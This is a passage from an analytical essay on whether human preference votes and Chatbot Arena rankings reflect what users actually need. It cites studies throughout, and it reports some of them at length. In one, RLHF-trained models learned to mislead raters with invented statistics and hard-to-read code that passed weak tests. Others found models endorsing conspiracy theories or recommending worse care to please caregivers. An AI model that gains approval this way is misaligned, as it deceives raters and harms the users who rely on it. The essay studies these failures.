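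The argument still holds if the simulator makes errors, as long as it ranks the options correctly. In the shopping example, if the simulator puts the chance of 8K at 45% instead of 30%, it values the purchase at −0.1, and the honest answer still scores higher. If it puts the chance at 60%, it values the purchase at 0.2, and training again rewards the unsupported claim. Customers then end up with the wrong television, even though the assistant has not manipulated the simulator.

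Simulating the customer is harder than simulating the product, because a customer's decision has to depend on what the assistant wrote, so the assistant can still learn to exploit any difference between simulated and real customers. Liang and colleagues compared their simulation with people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The model preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging for a choice between three products and no purchase, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and comparing the model with the majority ignores the participants who disagreed.

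Studies from 2026 found larger differences between simulated and real users in less constrained tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. On a 100-point index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated customers were too cooperative and tended to change course quietly where people would complain about a mistake. They also gave higher ratings than people did. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

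*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated shoppers overestimated an AI agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an agent trained on them could serve some customers worse than others.

Simulated users can also respond to uncertainty differently from people, which matters for an assistant deciding whether to admit ignorance. When Wang and Hu repeated the Rel-A.I. questions with language models, Phi-3.5-mini relied on 69% of the legal answers that expressed weak certainty, compared with 7% for people. In a separate test with models of up to 72 billion parameters, even the closest model's reliance rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points. If simulated customers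 relied on unsure answers as often as Phi did, an assistant trained with them would learn to expect more reliance on those answers than real customers would show.

Even accurate hindsight covers only the outcomes that the rater sees. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although it had information about another for $770. The customer learned that the purchased model had adjustable racks but not that a cheaper one did too, so the feedback could not penalize the omission.

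Other outcomes take too long to arrive. Liang and colleagues prove that the effect of everything after N steps of hindsight on a comparison is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards in one step and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If a benefit loses 10% of its weight with each month of delay, a year of hindsight reduces this limit to 28% of its starting value. If it loses only 1% a month, 89% remains. A television's resolution is apparent on the first evening, but the value of a course may depend on a job several years later. The course-advising experiment avoided this difficulty by defining success as choosing a course with a required feature, such as a certificate, at a low price. It did not measure whether anyone learned the subject.

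People may also fail to recognize a bad outcome after it has happened. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent personal messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many soon regretted it. In another group of about 50, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most people in this second group still expressed belief instead of regret. The researchers could only see regret expressed in the same conversation, so some people may have changed their minds later. But most of the people Claude had misled would have given it a good rating if asked during that conversation.

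## The case that a preference is the wrong measure of what a user needs

Hindsight feedback can correct a preference formed without a relevant fact, such as a television's resolution. But people also make choices they disapprove of even when they know all the relevant facts. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who enjoys smoking but worries about their health and dislikes the habit. They argue that people increasingly consult language models about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where what a person wants to hear often differs from what would serve them best. In such cases, even a vote that perfectly records a user's preference could be a poor measure of what they need.

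### The impulsive and the reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions the assumption that people's behaviour reveals what they want. In its example, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

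In one model, a person scrolling through posts or videos has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the site in the first place, knowing that the impulsive self may take over.

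Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and W the value of what the person could be doing instead. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q, and the impulsive self pulls the person on to the next item with probability p, which the model calls "moreishness". The expected number of items in a session is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

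and the expected net benefit to the reflective self is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wanted. The second covers the items they consume after losing interest, each of which gives them nothing and leaves them worse off by W. If S would be negative, the reflective self does not start the session. The table gives some results for v = 2 and W = 1.

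| Content | q | p | Items consumed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the person will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A platform can double a session from 5 items to 10 by holding people's interest for longer, which doubles their benefit, or by making the content more moreish, which removes the benefit entirely. Session length alone can't show which has happened. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting that keeps people longest always leaves them with no net benefit. If the platform makes its content any more moreish than that, they quit altogether. The platform in the model wants only to make its users happy, so the failure comes from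 using session length to measure their happiness.

Time spent can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching who would have been better off with a single short video. But engagement is a good guide when none of the content leaves people with a strong urge for more and all of it has about the same value.

The model is theoretical, and it describes how long people stay rather than how they choose between answers. A rater comparing two answers at least chooses deliberately, although an answer can still appeal to the impulsive self. The model also still uses preference to judge what a person needs, because it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. It therefore supports asking people at a calmer moment, or about a longer period, and then believing what they say.

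### Preferences as evidence of something else

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preference as the standard. They criticize ideas they call "preferentist": that preferences adequately represent human values, that rational people maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and that an AI system should do the same for one person or many.

Tan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often only when they have to choose. Someone deciding between a better job and living near a sick parent may have no preference until they have worked out what matters more to them, and may never find a common scale for the two. A reward model gives every answer a single number, which presupposes such a scale. They accept that assumption for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily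 weigh quality against cost, but reject it for an assistant that helps with many parts of a person's life over a long time.

Preferences also change. If someone changes their mind because they have learned something, a developer can aim for what the person would want if they were better informed. This approach doesn't help when a preference changes without new information, as when a person takes up an art to learn to appreciate it, or gets used to an oppressive or addictive environment. An AI system can also raise its ratings by changing what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish such a system from one that respects people's agency.

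The person who states a preference may not be the person affected by the advice. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested models on veterinary, pediatric and older-adult care, where a caregiver asks the questions. They kept the facts about the patient the same and varied what the caregiver wanted. When the caregiver preferred a clinically worse option, models became substantially more likely to switch from recommending appropriate care to recommending inappropriate care. The caregiver's approval of that advice would be a poor measure of how well it served the patient.

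In place of preferences, Tan and colleagues would use standards suited to a system's role. For a general assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good human assistant, who:

- doesn't presume to know what the person wants, or assume that a preference in one situation applies in another;
- recognizes that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best;
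- respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them;
- respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

The people affected would negotiate these standards, and different systems could have different ones.

Tan and colleagues think that RLHF already relies partly on judgments against a standard. OpenAI's contractors judged whether InstructGPT's answers met criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, not whether they would enjoy the answers as users. Votes can therefore still be useful evidence about a particular standard, but a vote on how well an answer follows instructions doesn't show whether the answer was good for the person overall.

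### An experiment on the question put to raters

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied the use of language models as authorities on personal questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether a relationship is right for someone. They call an answer "oracular" if it supplies the interpretation, decision or wording the person asked for. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, an oracular answer advises them to do it, while a less oracular one might describe PhD programs or encourage them to reflect on their reasons.

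The researchers retrained four small open models to be less oracular using direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In each pair, the worse answer was the original oracular one, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the better one.

They then recruited 200 people, of whom 198 passed a check for bots. Each person saw ten prompts, each with an answer from an original model and one from its retrained version. One group chose the answer they preferred. The other group chose the answer that would suit them better if they wanted to think the situation through and reach their own view.

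| Question | Share choosing the less oracular answer | p-value against an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | 46% | 0.006 |
| Which would you prefer if you wanted to work it out yourself? | 53% | 0.048 |

Changing the question changed which kind of answer won, so an ordinary vote can't stand in for a vote about self-discovery. The effect on individual choices was small, since only about seven people in a hundred would have to choose differently to produce it. The oracular answer got 47% of choices even when the question described a goal it was supposed to serve badly.

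The 53% result is also fragile. The test treats all the votes as independent, but each person cast ten, and even a slight tendency for people to answer consistently would raise the p-value above 0.05. The difference between the groups is more secure. With about 990 votes in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 11 percentage points, though this doesn't account for repeated votes by the same person.

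A small shift in votes can still matter to a ranking. On Arena's scale, winning 46% of the votes puts a model about 28 points behind its rival, and winning 53% puts it about 21 points ahead. That swing of nearly 50 points exceeds the 34 that separated first place from fifteenth in Arena's ranking. A general leaderboard would show a smaller swing, because the experiment used only personal questions and only pairs in which an LLM judge had found the retrained answer less oracular.

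The experiment doesn't show that the less oracular answers were better for anyone. Participants judged answers to other people's prompts, and nobody tracked what happened afterwards. Retraining may also have made the answers worse in other ways. A reward model gave the lowest quality scores to the models that had become least oracular, which could reflect a real loss of quality or the reward model's bias toward direct answers.

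It also doesn't show that users want to work things out for themselves, since the researchers supplied that goal. In another part of their research, they analysed the chat histories of 52 people and showed each person how often they had asked a model what to think or do. Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and 4 said less. In their own words, 19 said they intended to rely less on AI for such judgments. When asked how an AI system should answer personal questions, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, 6 towards being told what to do, and 24 wanted an equal balance. Many of these users apparently have the goal that the experiment assumed, but training every answer to serve it would go against the wishes of many others.

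### The charge of paternalism

Critics can reply that this approach replaces people's choices with a designer's idea of what is good for them. An adult who asks for a decision may have good reasons to want one. One of the 52 participants said they ask AI to decide when they are under stress, and prefer to figure things out themselves when life returns to normal. Cheng and colleagues take no position on which questions it is reasonable to hand over to AI.

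People also disagree about what a good assistant is. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found conflicting ideas of truthfulness and controversy over how human a model should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. They object to RLHF because it lets majority preferences override those of minorities, but a single standard set by a designer could do the same. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which favours designing AI for human flourishing, leaves open who is entitled to define flourishing and when a system may resist what a user says they want.

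Whether such a standard coerces people is less clear. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers a model that won't write in gender-sensitive language. The model doesn't forbid the user to write that way, but its designers may be coercing the user indirectly, depending on the circumstances. One circumstance is presumably whether the user can easily switch to another model.

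A designer's standard is also harder to check than a vote. Anyone can repeat a preference test, and the result may embarrass the developer who paid for it. A developer who claims to serve users' deeper interests can dismiss poor ratings as proof that users don't know what is good for them. Careful measurement doesn't remove this problem. In the oracle research, two annotators agreed well on which answers were oracular (Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but this doesn't show that less oracular answers are better.

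Tan and colleagues share some of this concern. They warn that building one powerful system to optimize everyone's preferences would probably end in a "tyranny of creator values". This is partly why they want many systems and negotiated standards. Negotiation would give users a say, but it is slow, and somebody has to decide who takes part.

Anderson and colleagues propose a more modest arrangement, in which developers would offer an optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. The user would choose whether the model acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. The model could disagree, but it would have to give reasons, and the user could overrule it. This answers much of the complaint about coercion. But the developer would still decide how to measure well-being, and the people who would benefit most may never turn the mode on. The arrangement also relies on a preference,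 since users choose the mode. Like the model of two selves, it gives more weight to the choice people make in advance than to the one they make in the moment.

### Telling a mistake from a disagreement

An evaluator who thinks people are choosing badly needs evidence beyond the choices themselves, because the same choices fit many combinations of values and errors. Tan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that behaviour alone can't even rule out that people are deliberately acting against their own preferences.

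One way to test a preference is to tell people a fact that the answer left out. If they then reverse their choice, as many customers of the shopping assistant reversed their ratings, the original preference was probably mistaken. Otherwise, the evaluator has to look for some other error.

Another test, which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, is to ask people how much time they want to spend on a platform and compare that with the time they actually spend. In the example above, someone using the much more moreish content wants 5 items and consumes 9. Suggesting a break also gives people a chance to reflect and leave. If many do, or if many voluntarily limit their use, the platform has reason to think that they were staying on impulse. Surveys can measure whether longer sessions leave people more or less satisfied. For chat assistants, developers could use these methods to look for people who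 repeatedly ask the assistant to make decisions they had planned to make themselves.

Regret should be interpreted carefully, because people can regret good decisions that turned out badly, and an evaluator can encourage regret. The report shown to the 52 participants labelled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of the first. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether anyone's behaviour changed for long.

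In a fairer experiment, researchers would ask people to state their goals in advance, randomly assign them direct or reflective answers to their own questions, and ask both groups weeks later about their progress and regrets. The group given reflective answers needs the same follow-up because people can also regret putting off a decision. If the people given direct answers made as much progress as the others and still wanted direct answers, the evaluator would have no evidence that their preference was a mistake and would only disagree with them about how people should live.

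That conclusion would not cover harm to others, such as the patient whose caregiver chose worse treatment. It would also be less secure if the model had changed users' goals or standards during the experiment, because they would be judging the answers by standards the answers had helped form. Recording users' standards beforehand would reveal a change, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to decide which changes are legitimate.

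## Whether preferred answers lead to better results

Preferences are easier to test on tasks where people agree about the goal. A programmer wants working code quickly, and someone with a question about a text wants the correct answer. On such tasks, researchers can record both which help people preferred and what they achieved with it.

### Programmers' choices and programmers' speed

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The others each had one model, which either suggested code as they typed (autocomplete) or answered questions in a chat window. The model's only information about the task was what the programmer typed. Hidden tests checked whether the finished code worked.

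The researchers in this experiment recorded how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, and asked them at the end to rate the model's helpfulness from 1 to 10. Nobody compared two answers side by side. People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
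| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 60 seconds faster | – | 6.9 |

People tended to accept more suggestions from models they found more helpful. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites earlier research with a similar result among users of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, whose sense of their own productivity correlated most strongly with how often they accepted its suggestions.

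Preference and speed also match for GPT-3.5, which came first on both acceptance and time. The mismatch is in the results for the two sizes of CodeLlama, Meta's coding model. In the chat version, people finished tasks 22.8% faster with the larger model than with the smaller (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). But they accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions, copied its code slightly less often and rated it less helpful.

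Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance, but four models are too few to establish this in general. The differences in acceptance and copying between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that these measures did not reflect the larger model's advantage than that they reversed it.

Of the programmers who commented on the larger model's autocomplete, 54% complained that it lacked context, and some said it suggested code in the wrong programming language. In chat, the model took about 10 seconds to respond, twice as long as the others. The delay did not significantly affect performance, but people may still reasonably prefer not to wait.

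The researchers got a better result by checking whether each accepted suggestion was still in the program after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama survived more often than code from the smaller CodeLlama, which matches the differences in speed. People often accept a suggestion just to see it formatted and then delete it, so accepting a suggestion is weak evidence that they will use the code.

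*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) is closer to an ordinary preference evaluation. Language models wrote plans for solving a task, and the researchers compared the plan people preferred with the one that helped them solve the task accurately and quickly. People preferred the more helpful of two plans less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Language models that judged the plans in their place did no better.

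People's mistakes in this study had a pattern. Brevity and overlap with the question's wording often predicted which plan people preferred, but not which one helped. A model that wrote in the preferred style could therefore gain votes without helping anyone more. If mistakes were equally likely to favor either model, enough votes of this quality could still rank the two correctly.

### Training a model on approval

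Raters' mistakes matter more when developers train models on their ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known solutions to measure raters' approval and the correctness of answers before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, 35 raters saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

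The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that students mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
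|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase. After the second kind of training, the raters made more errors than they would have by guessing at random.

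Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning. A developer with a thorough set of tests can reward working programs directly.

The experiment gave raters a hard task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, so reading one in full within three minutes would require several times the normal reading speed. Raters were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. They also judged one answer at a time, and seeing another answer beside it might have helped them catch some of the errors.

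The models are also old: they had about 7 billion parameters, came from the Llama 2 and first DeepSeek-Coder families, and learned a single task. The later RLHS experiments produced a similar pattern with Llama 3, but with simulated ratings. Prolific found that recent models are no more sycophantic than older ones, which is a reason not to assume that every generation misleads people more. This doesn't settle the question, because a wrong argument can convince people without flattering them.

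### What raters notice in the time they have

One explanation for such errors is that people read only part of an answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs of answers, with three people for each pair. The text stayed blurred except under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could record which words each person read.

People rarely skipped the beginning of an answer but often skipped its later part. They skipped an average of about 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, even though the answers averaged fewer than 150 words. Many answers from current assistants are much longer. But reading with a mouse pointer is slow, which may have encouraged people to stop early.

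Raters can sensibly stop reading early when the first lines show that an answer is bad. De Langis and colleagues infer that skimming does not necessarily harm the ratings, because raters who agreed with each other had read 58% of the words and those who disagreed had read 57%. But agreement doesn't rule out missed errors. Two people who both stop halfway through an answer will miss the same wrong dosage in its last sentence, and may agree for that reason.

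More effort isn't always enough to prevent mistakes. The students in the programming experiment spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes. These programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program was also wrong, passing 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

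In the reading task, the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. One rater approved a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The original model also invented evidence, but this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model occasionally switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Raters had been relying on such signs of carelessness to find errors, and the trained model still made errors but no longer showed these signs.

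The form of help also affects how people rate it. Programmers in the RealHumanEval study rated chat assistants as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed similarly with both.

### Judging whether AI saved time

People can misjudge how much AI helped them even after they finish the work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomized trial at METR, a research organization that measures AI systems' abilities. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developers could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

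Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before the study, the developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterward they still estimated that it had reduced it by 20%.

The developers in this trial assessed their own speed rather than choosing between two answers or two models, so their error is not direct evidence about Arena's votes. It does show a limit of asking people for feedback after the outcome. The developers had the finished code and had recorded their hours, but they couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. They were free to ignore the AI tools whenever they didn't expect them to help, yet tasks took longer on average when the tools were allowed.

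The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In an experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI. The missing tasks were probably those that AI would have shortened most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely to be larger. Developers who feel faster today may well be right that AI speeds them up.

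They may still be wrong about the amount. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median answers to the three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that don't matter much. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two of the questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

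Many other studies of coding assistants rely on how productive people feel. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, found that measures of time were based on participants' perceptions as often as on objective records. *Evolving with AI* (2026) collected both perceptions and logs. In the survey, 82.3% of developers felt more productive with AI, and in the logs, AI users typed more code over time. But developers who didn't use AI also typed more, so the increase alone doesn't show that AI users were right to feel more productive.

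Even an outcome that seems objective, such as whether a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) is merged, can record someone's approval. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied 297 developers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days because of a US export control directive. Most of their work moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

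This comparison concerns benchmark scores rather than preferences, but it shows how hard outcomes are to measure. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, about 95% of those merged were merged by the developer who proposed them, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge in these projects therefore mostly shows that the developer was satisfied with the code. More than 90% of pull requests also succeeded before Fable 5 appeared, so a better model had little room to raise the rate.

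### A preferred discussion without more agreement

Groups can also prefer help that has no measurable effect on their stated goal. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people met online in groups of three to divide money among charities. In each of three rounds, members privately proposed a division, discussed it by text for five minutes and then proposed again. Groups that agreed more had more influence over $7,200 in real donations.

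In the second experiment, 225 groups had one round without a facilitator and two with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as facilitator. Gemini summarized the discussion in one round and, in the other, intervened when it detected problems such as people agreeing without giving reasons. Participants significantly preferred having a facilitator, but agreement did not rise significantly.

That null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimated effects on agreement were positive and the groups had little room to improve. The median score after the first discussion was already 91.1 out of 100. There is also some evidence that people were more likely to want a facilitator when they needed one. People who cared more about the outcome were more likely to want a facilitator, and their groups tended to gain less agreement without one, although the second relationship was only marginally significant.

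Participants often said that the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, but messages were no more evenly spread among members than before, and groups wrote an average of 14 messages per round instead of 15. Message counts don't measure whether people felt listened to, which they may reasonably value even if they speak no more.

The facilitators also changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the facilitator that intervened, and 3.8 points less with the one that summarized, than without a facilitator. In the transcripts, the facilitators appear to have drawn attention to unusual proposals by repeating them. Participants could not have considered this shift when choosing a favourite round, because it is visible only when many groups are compared.

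The first experiment compared three models as facilitators. Participants preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku, but wrote more messages of their own with Haiku. The two preferred models wrote more than 500 words per discussion, while Haiku wrote 226. Parisi and colleagues can't establish from only three models whether the extra text caused the preference.

### When preference and results agree

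People's judgments of their own performance sometimes match their results. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) tested language-model support that adapted to a model of each user. People completed tasks with 62% accuracy when the support matched their user model, 55% when it was random and 51% when it was deliberately mismatched. They also rated their own performance highest when the support matched.

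The developers in METR's second experiment seem to have known which tasks AI would help with most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This is one analyst's estimate from data that METR considers weak. If it is right, people can overestimate the benefit of AI in general and still tell which tasks benefit more. Preference evaluations require only the second ability, because raters compare answers and don't estimate how much each one helps.

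No experiment covered here varied the type of task while keeping everything else the same, so any rule about when to trust a preference is tentative. The best-supported rule is that a preference is more trustworthy when the person can check the answer before judging it. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript and could see the tests it had to pass. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without it. The trial didn't compare preferred and rejected answers, but the programmers could quickly find out whether a suggestion worked.

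Preferences are more trustworthy if the rater has time to complete a check that covers most of the ways an answer can fail. The problems in the RLHF programming experiment came with an average of 34 tests each, while students in the pilot study wrote an average of 2.4. The students could run the programs, but a wrong program could still pass their few tests.

Seeing results quickly helps for the same reason. The code that programmers kept for a minute was better evidence than the code they first accepted. But ratings can still be wrong when tasks are short. Tasks in the RealHumanEval study took about six minutes, and people's ratings did not reflect the advantage of the larger CodeLlama model.

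The evidence that familiarity with a subject helps people judge answers is the weakest. Such knowledge should make errors easier to spot, and the graduate students who checked Arena's answers did notice mistakes that ordinary voters overlooked. But METR's developers knew their projects very well and still misjudged whether AI had saved them time. Familiarity may also reduce how much AI helps. According to *One Developer Is All You Need*, a trial with 4,867 developers at several companies found an average productivity gain of 26%. Most of the gain was among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. The developers who gained most were therefore probably less able to judge the quality of the code they received.

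## Correcting votes for style, selection and false claims

Hidden tests can catch a program that only looks right, but most Arena prompts have no such test, so Arena has to improve its ranking using the votes, the answers and its records of which developer entered which model. Since 2024 it has introduced corrections for developers who publish only their best results, for answers that win votes through their presentation, and for false claims that raters overlook.

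### Publishing the best of many scores

Suppose a developer privately enters 27 identical copies of a model and each receives 1,000 votes. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest of the 27 will on average be about two standard errors, or 22 points, above the true value. By publishing only that score, the developer gains about 22 points without improving the model.

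*The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that some developers had this opportunity. Many of its researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025, and 10 from Google. They also simulated the advantage but gave inconsistent estimates of its size, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

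Arena replied that the size of this simulated boost depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 14 points for the same numbers of tests and votes, so Arena's figure is plausible for the benefit from luck alone. Arena also said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena's system had room for.

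The Cohere researchers tried the strategy on the real site by entering two identical copies of an image-reading model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can withdraw the lower score benefits from the noise by keeping the higher one.

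Votes cast after a model's release reduce this advantage. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, a model that its developer tested anonymously is labelled "preliminary" until it collects enough of these votes. If Arena pools the old and new votes, 3,000 new votes would halve a boost that came from 3,000 earlier ones. Discarding the earlier votes would remove the boost at once. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended a stricter rule, under which Arena would publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time.

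These measures address leads that arise by chance. A variant that raters really prefer to the others will keep its lead however many new votes are collected.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1,417, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then discovered that the version on Arena was not the one Meta had released, as heise online reported in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta described the Arena version as optimized for conversation.

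In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and said it was updating its policies. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the standard version ranked 32nd on April 12 and that many models' scores differed only marginally.

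More votes would not have corrected the original ranking, because people who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one raters had liked. Arena can prevent this by ranking only the versions that the public can use, but a developer could still tune a model to win votes and then release it. The Decoder reported that when *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, Arena's operators defended this kind of tuning, saying it was "a positive thing" if private tests helped models satisfy millions of people's preferences. Whether users benefit depends on what the developer changed to win those votes.

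### Gains that may be specific to Arena

Developers with plenty of Arena's data can tune a model to its prompts and raters without testing many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total. *The Leaderboard Illusion* listed models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, separately at 29.7%. Adding them brings its figure for open models to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

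The Cohere researchers estimated how much training on Arena data helps by training a small model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, where GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

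| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

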